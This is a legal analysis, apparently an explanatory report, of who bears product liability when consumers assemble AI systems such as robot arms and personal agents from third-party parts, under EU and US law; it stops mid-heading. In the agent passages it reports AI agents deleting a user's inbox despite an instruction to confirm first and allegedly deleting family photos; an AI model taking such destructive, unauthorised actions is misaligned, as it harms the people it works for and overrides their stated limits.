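# Product Liability for AI Systems That Consumers Assemble from Third-Party Parts

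## Self-assembled AI systems and the basics of product liability

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Courts and legislatures built it around goods that leave a factory complete, such as cars, bottled drinks and medicines. Some people now assemble AI systems themselves. A self-assembled AI system is one that a person puts together for personal use from different suppliers' parts, including at least one AI model, which is a program that learned its behaviour from data. The parts, also called components, can be physical, like a motor, or digital, like the model. The person who combines them is the self-assembler.

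Robot kits that run downloaded models are the clearest example of a self-assembled AI system. The SO-101, a desktop arm with a published design, comes as a set of motors and a controller board. The buyer prints or orders the plastic parts, wires the arm and installs LeRobot, free control software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the software runs models ranging from small ones that imitate recorded movements to large ones that combine vision, language and action.

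Users assemble personal agents, programs that carry out tasks in their owner's accounts and files, in much the same way. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's own devices and connects to services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The user chooses its language model, which can be ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini according to the security company Trend Micro, and adds "skills", small packages that teach the agent a routine. *Zero to Agent in 30 Minutes* (Smith, 2026) offers to take a reader through the whole process in half an hour. Driver-assistance devices are the third kind on sale today. A car owner plugs in an aftermarket computer and loads software that steers the car, such as the open-source openpilot.

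### Who supplies what

| Role | What they do | With a robot arm | With a personal agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model vendor | Trains a model and offers it for download or rent | Publisher of the model that chooses the movements | Company that rents out the language model |
| Hardware maker | Makes the physical parts | Seller of the arm kit | Maker of the computer |
| Program author | Writes the software that joins the model to everything else | Developers of the control program | Developers of the agent program and its add-ons |
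| Repository | Hosts models and programs for others to download | Site with the model files | Site with the program or the skills |
| Integrator | Combines parts as a business and supplies the system to others | Firm selling a ready-to-run arm | Firm selling an agent already set up |
| Self-assembler | Combines parts for personal use | Hobbyist | Owner of the files and accounts |

Anyone who supplies a part before final assembly is an upstream supplier, but one party can hold several roles. Hugging Face writes LeRobot, runs a repository, and calls the arm its flagship robot in its assembly instructions, *SO-101*. The kit seller Seeed Studio takes responsibility for the quality of the hardware and refers unresolved software problems to the LeRobot project, yet its guide, *Getting Started with SO-ARM100 and SO-ARM101 Robotic Arms in LeRobot*, has the buyer install Seeed's own verified copy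 of that software. The guide also has a route for people who bought the arm pre-assembled, which brings Seeed closer to an integrator. A self-assembler can also become a program author in a small way. Benmerzoug, in *LeRobot & SO-101*, describes buying the motor kit without the plastic parts, running into bugs in LeRobot and submitting two fixes. Authorship can also change hands. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was joining OpenAI while the program passed to a foundation, so someone with a claim against OpenClaw's "author" would first have to work out who that is.

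### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so an injured person has to show what the maker did wrong. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. For example, a robot arm's motor limiter, the part that caps how hard a motor can push, might leave the factory with a fault that no reasonable inspection would have caught. A person hurt as a result would lose a negligence claim against the maker but win a strict liability claim.

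American courts sort defects into three kinds, and the strictness of liability depends on the kind. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how the division came about. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's blueprint, like the faulty limiter, and liability for it is strict in the full sense. A design defect is in the blueprint itself, so every unit has it. Most courts look for one by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious, and courts again ask what was reasonable.

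Suppose a robot arm has a 1 in 10,000 chance, over its life, of causing a €100,000 injury, which is an expected loss of €10 per arm. A lower force limit would halve that chance and add €3 to the cost of each arm. Because the change would prevent €5 of expected loss for €3, a court that weighs risk against benefit would probably call the original design defective. If the change cost €8, the maker could leave it out and owe nothing on this ground for the injuries it would have prevented.

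European law has a single test for all defects, the safety that people are entitled to expect. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, thinks it is misleading to call the European regime strict, as most people do. In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), a summary of his work on the subject, he points out that a claimant under the EU's 1985 directive still has to establish a defect, and that this involves considering the cost of precautions and the size and probability of the harm, just as in a negligence case.

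Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a flaw in it looks like a design defect, the type of defect for which strict liability is least strict. It is also unclear what a court should compare the model with to decide whether it is defective. Wagner rejects comparison with a human, because algorithms avoid many accidents that people cause and cause some that people would avoid. Comparing algorithms with each other is also a problem, because only the best one on the market would pass and every other maker would have to pay for all the accidents its algorithm caused.

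An American claimant may also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Courts have kept services outside strict liability and have often asked whether the thing sold was tangible. Sharkey argues that courts should instead ask whether the claim arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, but a court could decline to do so for a model file that a hobbyist downloaded at home.

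### Why the maker of the finished product usually pays

The usual defendant is the company that made the finished product, even when another company made the part that failed. In the leading American case, MacPherson v. Buick, decided in New York in 1916, a car wheel made by another company collapsed. Buick was liable because a reasonable inspection would have found the weakness before the car went on sale, even though the driver had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick.

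Sharkey lists the reasons courts later gave for going beyond negligence. The manufacturer can test the product and track what goes wrong with it. It can spread losses over all its customers, through insurance or a slightly higher price. And an injured stranger can hardly reconstruct what happened inside a factory. Lawyers interested in economics sum up the testing argument with the phrase "cheapest cost avoider", meaning that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

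The supplier of a defective part can also be liable, in which case the damages have to be divided. Suppose a court holds a kit maker and a model vendor liable for the same €100,000 injury and sets their shares at 30 and 70 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full sum from either of them. If the kit maker pays it all, it has recourse, a right to recover €70,000 from the model vendor. If the model vendor is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money or insurance to pay, the kit maker bears the whole €100,000 and the injured person is still paid in full. Many American states have limited this rule, at least for some claims. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the injured person in this case gets €30,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

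This process works well enough in an ordinary supply chain. The injured person sues the car company, which then divides the loss with the wheel's maker under a contract they negotiated, and both can use test records to argue their case. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on component-supplier law for factors that could guide how liability is divided when AI is involved, including the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, and whether a supplier should have foreseen the use that caused the harm.

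### When no business makes the finished system

CLM, an association of insurance-claims and litigation professionals, lists the possible defendants when a home robot hurts someone: the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the model, the integrator who packaged everything together, and the owner who gave an ambiguous command. A self-assembled system has no company acting as integrator, the role a carmaker fills for a car. The remaining companies each made a part, which a private individual then assembled into the finished system. Product liability is aimed at businesses, so a claim against that individual will normally be for negligence, and the individual may have no insurance that covers it.

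When a consumer assembles the system, the injured person loses a solvent defendant. In addition, nobody was in a position to test the parts together before use, and nobody holds the contracts through which a manufacturer would pass the cost back to the supplier at fault.

Wagner anticipated the problem in 2018. He argues that an autonomous machine takes control away from its user, and that its behaviour depends on an algorithm identical across a whole fleet. The manufacturer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider and perhaps the only party able to avoid accidents at all, so he concludes that liability should move from users to manufacturers. He opposes strict liability for users because it would relieve the companies that control the safety features of accident costs. He also opposes making robots legal persons, or "ePersons", an idea the European Parliament had floated in 2017. An ePerson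 would shield the people behind it much as a company shields its shareholders, and victims would bear the losses it could not cover.

All of this assumes, as Wagner acknowledges, that hardware and software come as a closed bundle that the user cannot alter. If users can instead compile a robot from "unbundled" hardware and software, or tamper with its safety features, he considers it unacceptable to make the victim work out which component caused the accident. The ePerson would then be useful after all, because it would give the victim a single party to claim against, backed by compulsory liability insurance. The robot's insurers would take on the burden of proof, seek recourse from the hardware manufacturer, the programmer or the user, and bear the risk that recourse fails.

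Wagner added that lawmakers should concentrate on product liability until unbundling happened on a significant scale. Whether it now has is a matter of judgement, though agents are much further along than robots because software parts cost little and take minutes to combine. The proposal itself seems to have a more serious problem. Wagner would require insurance from whoever puts a robot on the market or otherwise "sets it free", and with a self-assembled robot that is the hobbyist. A manufacturer that skips compulsory insurance is fairly easy to find, but a hobbyist is not, and the victim of an uninsured robot would again have to work out which component failed. Even when the robot is insured, the insurer still has to find out which component failed, although it is better equipped to do so than the victim, who has the money in the meantime.

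### The robot arm and the guest

A hobbyist buys a robot arm kit from a hardware maker and downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, from a model vendor. A third supplier provides the control program that turns the model's outputs into motor commands. The hobbyist assembles the arm, and it works for some weeks. Then, while passing cups across a table, it swings up and hits a guest in the eye. The guest, who bought none of the parts and accepted no supplier's terms of use, suffers a loss of €100,000.

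One possible cause is a faulty motor limiter, which let the arm move with more force than its specification allows. Another is that the hardware worked correctly but the model mistook the guest's face for the place where the cup belonged.

The hobbyist may also have made a wiring mistake. The SO-101's motors share a single cable, and each needs its own number. The instructions have the builder connect the motors one at a time while a script assigns the numbers. If the builder plugs in the wrong motor at one step, two joints can end up with each other's numbers, so that a command meant for the wrist turns the shoulder.

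The last possibility is an interaction failure, in which each part meets its own specification but the parts cause harm when used together. Suppose the control program delays camera images by a third of a second, as its documentation permits, but the model was trained on images that arrived without delay. The arm then reaches for where the cup was a third of a second ago. Each supplier can show that its part works as described. An integrator would have had a good chance of catching the delay by testing the complete arm with people moving around it.

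These causes implicate different parties: the hardware maker, the model vendor, the hobbyist and, for the interaction failure, nobody in particular. They may all look the same to the guest. The hobbyist's own conduct complicates each one, because Seeed Studio tells users to keep at least a metre away and to make sure people nearby know the arm may move suddenly. If the hobbyist's kit came with a similar warning, a guest sitting within reach is evidence of the hobbyist's negligence even if the limiter was faulty.

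In a variant of the case, the system is a personal agent that deletes its owner's family files. The owner is both self-assembler and victim, and nobody is physically injured. Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. She called moving from a small test inbox to her real one a "rookie mistake". By her account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the instruction disappeared during context compaction, in which an agent program condenses a long conversation to fit the model's working memory.

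On that account, the program may have condensed badly, the model may have acted too readily on what remained, or the owner may have given the agent too much access. The AI Incident Database entry names Steinberger and other agent developers, as well as Yue as the person who deployed the agent, but no model vendor. In a similar case that month, an investor alleged that Claude Cowork, an agent that Anthropic sells as a finished product, had deleted some fifteen years of family photos, which he later recovered with Apple's help. The database lists Anthropic as the only developer in that case.

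## The EU Product Liability Directive when no business made the finished system

If the robot arm injures the guest in the European Union, the claim will soon fall under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive that Wagner discussed and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Each member state must write the Directive into national law. Article 3 forbids national rules that protect injured people more or less than the Directive does, except where the Directive expressly allows them. Only the articles are binding, but judges use the recitals to resolve doubts about their wording. The recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain what the legislators had in mind, and several points that matter for self-assembled systems appear only there.

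To recover without proving carelessness, the guest needs a product, a manufacturer who supplied it commercially, a defect, and a type of loss the Directive covers. The hobbyist counts as the finished arm's manufacturer under the Directive, but the arm never reaches the market. The guest therefore has to apply the same test to each part.

### Which parts are products

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. Kiefer's *Software providers beware* explains that lawyers had disagreed about whether the old directive covered software. Under Recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, reached through a network or rented as a service, and the recital's examples include AI systems. The motors, the controller board, the control program and the language model that an agent's owner rents by the month are all products.

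The downloaded model is probably a product under the Directive, but this is less certain. Recital 13 excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books and the "mere source code" of software. A vendor might argue that a file of trained parameters is only information, because it is a list of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. That argument will probably fail. The recital includes software partly because running it can cause damage, and the arm moves only because a computer is running the model. Recital 16 applies similar reasoning to design files for 3D printers. A digital file as such is not a product, but a file with the functional information needed to make an object automatically is one. If the hobbyist printed the arm's plastic parts from such a file, its publisher could be liable for a bracket that snaps, provided the publisher acted commercially.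 Still, the Directive mentions AI systems but never AI models, so a vendor facing a €100,000 claim has good reason to test the point in court.

Some hobbyists train a small model on movements they have recorded. The hobbyist has then made the model as well, so the guest has one fewer supplier to sue.

### Why the hobbyist drops out

Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has one made, sells one under their own name, or produces one for their own use. The definition covers individuals as well as companies, so a person who assembles a robot arm at home and installs a model on it fits the own-use wording.

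But the Directive applies only to products that someone has placed on the market or put into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge (Article 4(7) and (8)). Putting a product into service means using it commercially for the first time when nobody has placed it on the market, such as when a factory starts using a machine it built for its own production line (Article 4(9)). The hobbyist does neither, because they supply the arm to nobody and use it at a private table. If the guest sued under the Directive, the hobbyist could rely on Article 11(1)(a), which exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

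The own-use definition does have an effect when the builder is in business. Suppose a café owner assembles the same arm from the same parts to hand cups to customers. The owner has made a product for their own use and put it into service commercially, so the owner, like a carmaker, is liable to an injured customer even without being at fault.

Self-employed people can easily overlook that using a tool they built themselves in their business may make them its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional who builds his own software with an AI coding tool, concludes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a business does not become a manufacturer merely by using software internally, and he sees no problem with the desktop tools that only he uses. His conclusion is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, because another company has already put ChatGPT on the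 market. It looks too optimistic for tools he built himself and uses in his business, since Article 4(9) covers the first commercial use of a product that has not been supplied before. A freelancer who assembles an agent for client work is in the same position.

The guest can sue the private hobbyist only under national fault law, which Article 2(4)(b) leaves in place. The guest must show that the hobbyist was careless, for example by seating people within reach of an arm whose seller advises keeping a metre away, and that the carelessness caused the injury. A hobbyist who was not careless normally owes nothing. Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to run compensation schemes for victims when nobody is liable or the liable parties are insolvent.

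### When a maker answers for other people's parts

The kit maker's product is the kit, and its liability for a model the hobbyist adds depends on whether the addition was within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), adding a component is within that control if the manufacturer does it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing it. A manufacturer also keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through another company. If a defective component was added within the manufacturer's control, Article 8(1) makes both the manufacturer and the component's maker liable for the damage.

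A manufacturer can consent to a part that the buyer installs. Recital 50 describes a smart television that its maker presents as including a video application, although the buyer must download the application from another company's website after purchase. If the application is defective, the television maker is liable together with the application's maker. Under Recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or not prohibiting a component.

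If a kit maker advertises an arm that clears the table and tells buyers to download the table-clearing model from another company's site, it is in the same position as the television maker. It is liable for a defect in the model. If it only publishes a list of models that work well with its arm, it has recommended brands and is not liable for defects in those models. Seeed Studio is closer to the television maker for the control program, because its guide has the buyer install a verified copy of LeRobot that Seeed itself supplies. The publisher of an agent program whose users choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seems only to have made a connection possible. The argument for consent would be stronger if the program came with one model already selected.

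One phrase in Article 8(1) could undermine this division. The manufacturer's liability extends to a component that joined "a product within that manufacturer's control", and under recital 19 a kit maker that can still send firmware updates has the kit within its control. If "within that manufacturer's control" describes the product, this kit maker would be liable for every model that any buyer connected to the arm. If it describes the act of joining, the kit maker is liable only for models whose connection it carried out or approved. The second reading is very likely right, because the first would leave the limits in recital 18 with almost no effect on connected products, and recital 36 expressly deals with components that join a product outside its manufacturer's control. The ability to send updates still affects the maker's responsibility for its own product after the sale.

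### Parts that nobody authorised

In a typical self-assembled system, no manufacturer approved the combination. Article 8(1)(b), which covers makers of defective components, does not seem to apply, because it requires the component to have been joined to the product within the manufacturer's control. According to recital 36, the injured person can then claim from the component's maker if the component is itself a product. The model vendor is liable under Article 8(1)(a) as the manufacturer of a defective product, so a court has to judge whether the model itself is defective.

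The guest therefore has to show that the model itself lacked the safety people may expect of it, not just that the arm as a whole was dangerous. If the guest succeeds, the vendor seems to lack one of the usual defences. Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker from liability if it proves that the finished product was defective because of its design or because of instructions from its manufacturer. The defence covers only component makers liable under Article 8(1)(b). For example, a model might sometimes overshoot its target by a few centimetres, which is harmless with the weak motors its vendor had in mind. If a company builds the model into an arm with much stronger motors, the vendor can try to attribute the whole defect to that design choice. If a hobbyist makes the same choice at home, the vendor apparently cannot use this defence.

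The vendor can argue that the defence still applies. The hobbyist is a manufacturer under the own-use wording of Article 4(10) and joined the model to the arm. Taken literally, the model was therefore joined to a product within its manufacturer's control, so Article 8(1)(b) and the defence both apply. But the finished arm never reached the market and is outside the Directive, and it would be strange to treat the hobbyist as a manufacturer only to excuse the vendor. The wording does not settle the matter, though the objection seems stronger than the vendor's argument. Without the defence, the vendor can still argue that the model was safe for every use the vendor should have expected, or that the strong motors were the only cause of the accident.

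### What makes a part defective

Article 7 requires a product to provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law demands. According to recital 30, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not those of the injured person. A part can meet its specification and still fail this test. Article 7(2) lists circumstances for the court to weigh, including the instructions for assembly and installation.

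Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, and recital 31 gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration. The hobbyist's mistake, connecting the wrong motor halfway through a repetitive numbering procedure, is quite similar. If a simple check would have caught the swap, such as having the builder confirm that each joint moves on command at low power, the guest can argue that the kit or the program with the numbering script was defective. If the instructions were clear and a careful builder would have noticed, the mistake is the hobbyist's alone.

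Under Article 7(2)(d), the court also considers the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This is the relevant rule for an interaction failure like the one in the example, where the control program passed on its camera images late. If control programs commonly have such delays, the vendor of a model for robot arms should have expected them, and a model that fails because of them may be defective. The program may also be defective if its author should have expected people to run it with models that need images without delay. If both are defective, the guest could claim from either the vendor or the author. If the combination was unusual, perhaps neither part is defective, and the guest bears the loss unless the hobbyist was careless.

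The rule is in some tension with recital 18. A maker that recommends a model is not liable for the model's defects, but after recommending it, the maker can hardly argue that the combination was unforeseeable. Publishing a list of compatible parts therefore exposes a supplier to claims about how those parts work together. Suppliers may respond by testing the combinations they list, or by not publishing a list.

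It is harder to say how safe the public may expect a downloaded model to be. The model's presentation counts, and many vendors describe their models as research material. Such labels have limited value, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under recital 32, a maker is still liable for harm from a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. That recital mainly concerns products that keep learning after release, and it less clearly covers a model with fixed parameters that reacts badly to a scene absent from its training data. The guest does not have to prove that the vendor could have trained a better model, and under Article 7(3) the existence of a better model does not by itself make this one defective.

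### Updates and defences

Under the Directive, a maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market (Article 11(1)(c)). A kit maker could use this defence if the hobbyist had damaged the motor limiter while fitting it. Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if these were within the manufacturer's control. For example, if the kit maker's firmware update doubles the force of the arm two years after the sale, the kit maker is liable for the result.

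A missing update can itself be the defect, but recital 51 makes an exception where the owner fails to install an update that the maker supplied. If the firmware was unsafe from the start, the hobbyist's failure to install a fix does not protect the kit maker from the guest's claim. If the firmware became unsafe only because of a newly found security hole, and the kit maker promptly supplied a fix, the guest is left with a fault claim against the hobbyist. Vendors of downloadable models often publish new versions but cannot replace the copy on a hobbyist's computer. It is an open question whether publishing a new version counts as the "ability to supply" updates, and so as continuing control, though it seems to fit the words of Article 4(5).

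The model vendor's most promising defence may be the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the vendor itself knew. If the vendor keeps control of the model, the relevant period continues until that control ends, so the vendor of a hosted model has to keep up with research for longer than one that released a file once. Product Law Perspective, a blog by product liability lawyers, says this defence excludes software defects within the manufacturer's control. That appears to be a misreading, because Article 11(2) makes an exception only to point (c), the defence about later defects.

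### What the guest and the builder can recover

Under Article 6 the following losses are recoverable:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Compensation covers all material loss, such as medical bills and lost income, and covers pain and suffering where national law provides for it. Kiefer notes that the new rules drop the old €500 excess on property damage and the €85 million ceiling for death and injury. Pure financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

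Under the Directive, a builder cannot claim for a kit wrecked by its own faulty motor, because the kit is the defective product. The Directive also excludes damage to a product caused by a defective component that was added under the manufacturer's control. This exclusion does not cover a model that the builder added without the kit maker's approval, so if the model wrecks the arm by driving it into a wall, the builder can claim the price of the arm from the model vendor.

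In the variant where a personal agent deletes its owner's family files, the loss is the cost of recovering or restoring them. Under recital 20, there is normally no material loss if the owner has a backup or gets the data back for free. The investor who used Claude Cowork got fifteen years of photos back with help from the computer's maker, and an owner in that position would probably receive no compensation for the photos themselves. The family could be compensated for the sentimental value of lost pictures only as far as national law allows.

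The directive does not protect data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately (recital 22). It does cover physical property with mixed uses, such as a laptop used for both work and family. An inbox like Summer Yue's would be excluded if she used it for work. If an agent wiped a folder containing both invoices and holiday pictures, the owner would at best have a claim for the pictures.

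### Whose mistakes reduce the payment

Under Article 13(1), a third party's act or omission does not reduce a supplier's liability for a defective product. In the guest's claim, the hobbyist is a third party. Suppose the motor limiter was faulty and the hobbyist carelessly seated the guest too close. The guest can collect the full €100,000 from the kit maker, which may then seek a contribution from the hobbyist if national law allows it. If a court put the hobbyist's share at 40 per cent and the hobbyist had no money, the kit maker would bear that €40,000 as well.

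The injured person's own fault can, however, reduce compensation (Article 13(2)). If the arm hits the hobbyist instead, and a court finds that leaning over a moving arm contributed 40 per cent, the hobbyist may receive only €60,000. An owner who gave an AI agent access to everything without a backup may also receive less. Both rules apply only when there is a defect. If the hobbyist's wiring was the only thing wrong, no supplier owes anything to the hobbyist or to anyone else the arm injures.

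Where two suppliers are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, and Article 14 allows the one that paid to seek recourse from the other under national law. Article 12(2) lets an integrator agree by contract not to seek recourse from a small or micro-enterprise that supplied it with defective software. When a hobbyist assembles the system, there is no integrator to make such an agreement. Under Article 15, no contract term, including one the hobbyist accepted, can reduce what the injured person can claim.

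If a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) says who else can be held liable: the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that handled the warehousing and shipping. This gives the guest someone in the EU to sue if the kit was sold through a European importer. A hobbyist who orders a kit directly from abroad for personal use is not an importer, because an importer must place the product on the market. A model downloaded from a foreign server may have no importer or shipper, so the guest may have to pursue the vendor abroad.

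The time limits also run separately for each part. An injured person must start a claim within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the liable party, and the right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. If a motor sold in 2027 goes into a new arm in 2035 and injures someone in 2038, the right to claim against the motor's maker will normally have expired a year earlier.

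### The robot arm under the Directive

The guest has to find out which of the possible causes was the real one, though the Directive's rules on evidence help somewhat. One of the suppliers may also be exempt because it offered free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. The analysis below leaves both problems aside.

| What went wrong | Who may be liable without fault | What the case turns on | The hobbyist's position |
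| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty motor limiter | Kit maker | Little, once the fault is established | Liable only for careless use |
| Model mistook the guest's face for the cup's place | Model vendor, and also the kit maker if it presented the model as part of the kit | How safe people may expect the model to be | Liable only for careless use |
| Two motors swapped | Kit maker or program author, if the procedure made the mistake too easy | Whether a better procedure would have prevented it | Liable if the mistake was careless |
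| Delayed camera images | Model vendor, program author or both | Whether the combination was foreseeable | Liable if the hobbyist ignored a warning about delays |

If the arm had come ready-made from an integrator, the integrator would be liable in the first and last cases, and in the model case too if the complete arm was unsafe. If the integrator had swapped the motors in its own factory, the swap would count as a defect in its product. The guest would not need to know which part had failed.

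In the case of the agent that deletes files, the possible defendants are the publisher of the agent program and the vendor of the language model. The program may be defective if it dropped the owner's instruction to ask before deleting, and the case for a defect is stronger because users foreseeably connect the program to models that act quickly. The model vendor can reply that its model acted reasonably on the text it received. An owner who paid €2,000 for data recovery could claim that sum from the publisher or vendor whose product was defective, less a share for the owner's own carelessness.

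### Where the Directive is law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey published about four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany has since finished too, and its parliament passed the new act on 8 October. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) describes the act as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria published a draft on 23 October, but Januschewsky reports that the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

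The guest is in a poor position if the member state is late to implement the Directive, because the Directive does not apply directly inside member states (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Until the national parliament acts, a claimant has to rely on the old statute, under which it is disputed whether software is a product.

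Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026" and kept the 1985 directive for products marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December". In a self-assembled system, the date applies to each part separately. A robot arm built in 2027 can combine motors sold in 2025, under the old rules, with a control program released in 2027, under the new ones. It is less clear which rules apply to a model that its vendor first published in November 2026 and a hobbyist downloads the following spring. The answer depends on when the product was first supplied, and the text does not specify whether that means the published version or the individual copy.

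National laws will also differ on some points that affect the example. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft has no development-risk defence, so a model vendor there would be liable even for a failure nobody could have foreseen. They also found that the German and Slovak drafts omit the special rule allowing small software firms to contract out of recourse. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already permits such agreements. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) raises the open question of whether claimants in Germany can still bring fault-based claims against manufacturers alongside the new regime.

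### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for the claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022 alongside the draft Product Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims for harm caused by AI. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

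The proposal would have applied to people like the hobbyist. Under its Article 4(6), the presumption could apply against someone using an AI system privately only if that person had materially interfered with the conditions of its operation, or had been required and able to determine those conditions and had failed to do so. Someone who chose the model, wired the motors and set the force limits would probably have met one of these tests. The guest would still have had to prove that the hobbyist was careless, but might not have had to prove that the carelessness made the arm swing. The proposal would not have changed the hobbyist's ability to pay.

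In October 2026 the subject returned to the European Parliament. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. Incidents with AI agents, some during testing before any commercial release, had made the debate more urgent. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member compared AI with a household appliance: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But the maker of a defective phone charger is already liable without fault, and so is a company that sells a defective AI system. New rules on fault would matter more for the hobbyist, whom the Product Liability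 Directive does not cover.

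## The US rule on suppliers of parts

The United States has no counterpart to the Directive. Product liability there is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. When the defendant supplied only a part, courts usually apply the component parts doctrine, under which the supplier of a sound part is normally not liable for a defect in the finished product. The doctrine grew out of lawsuits over factories and vehicles, where the injured person could still sue the company that had put the parts together.

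### Section 5

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is the usual statement of the doctrine. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published this summary of the case law in 1998, and it becomes law in a state only when that state's courts adopt it. Section 5 makes the commercial supplier of a part liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. The first is when the part itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The second is when the supplier plays a substantial role in integrating its part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. In the second situation, the supplier can be liable even if its part is not defective.

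Tennessee adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case about an interaction failure. Davis worked at a Sharp factory in Memphis, on a line of six Komatsu presses. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something breaks it. Another company, Orii, had laid out the line to Sharp's specifications, and the robot that unloaded the last press stood inside the area that press's beam protected. The line could therefore run only with that beam switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

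Davis's own expert witness criticised the line but not the press as a separate product. The federal trial court dismissed his claims against Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law included the component parts doctrine. The Tennessee court answered that it did, and that every court to consider the question had adopted the doctrine. By then Davis had settled with Orii, but the guest in the robot arm example has no company like Orii to settle with.

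Under comment e, an official note to section 5, a supplier plays a substantial role if, for example, it designs a part to work specifically within the finished product, helps change the product so that the part fits, or has a large say in choosing the part that best suits the product. Making a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough by itself.

### The reasons for the rule, and the hobbyist

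One reason for the doctrine is that many parts have many uses. *Products liability* (Veen, 2009), an article for plaintiffs' lawyers on how to defeat the defence, gives the example of a screw maker, who knows about screws but cannot be expected to know the risks of every air conditioner, computer case or toy that contains them. Learning those risks could easily cost the maker more than it earns from the screws.

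The other reason is that the buyer usually knows more about the finished product than the supplier does. According to comment a, liability would force the supplier to review the decisions of a business that is already responsible for the product. The Florida Bar similarly describes section 5 as recognizing that finished-product makers are the experts on their own products. Under comment b, quoted in Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, when a "sophisticated buyer" integrates a part, the supplier need not warn anyone that the part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose.

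The argument from many uses is still somewhat persuasive when the buyer is a hobbyist, because the vendor of a general language model cannot study every agent that people build around it. The argument is much weaker for the vendor of a model trained to move one type of robot arm, or for the seller of a kit whose guide names the control program, because these suppliers could test the few combinations they expect most buyers to use.

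The argument that a supplier can rely on the buyer's knowledge mostly fails here, because a hobbyist following an online guide is neither an expert nor a business responsible for a finished product. Comment b notes that courts had not yet decided whether a supplier must warn when it knows both the risks of integration and that the buyer is unaware of them. A court could reasonably require a warning, but it would go to the hobbyist and would help the guest only if the hobbyist acted on it.

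In a 1980 Pennsylvania case that *Davis* quotes, a federal court reasoned that the cost of making suppliers hire experts outweighed the benefit of giving plaintiffs "an additional pocket to look to for recovery". But if the hobbyist has no money or insurance, the supplier is the plaintiff's only source of recovery.

### The brake switch in the Ford

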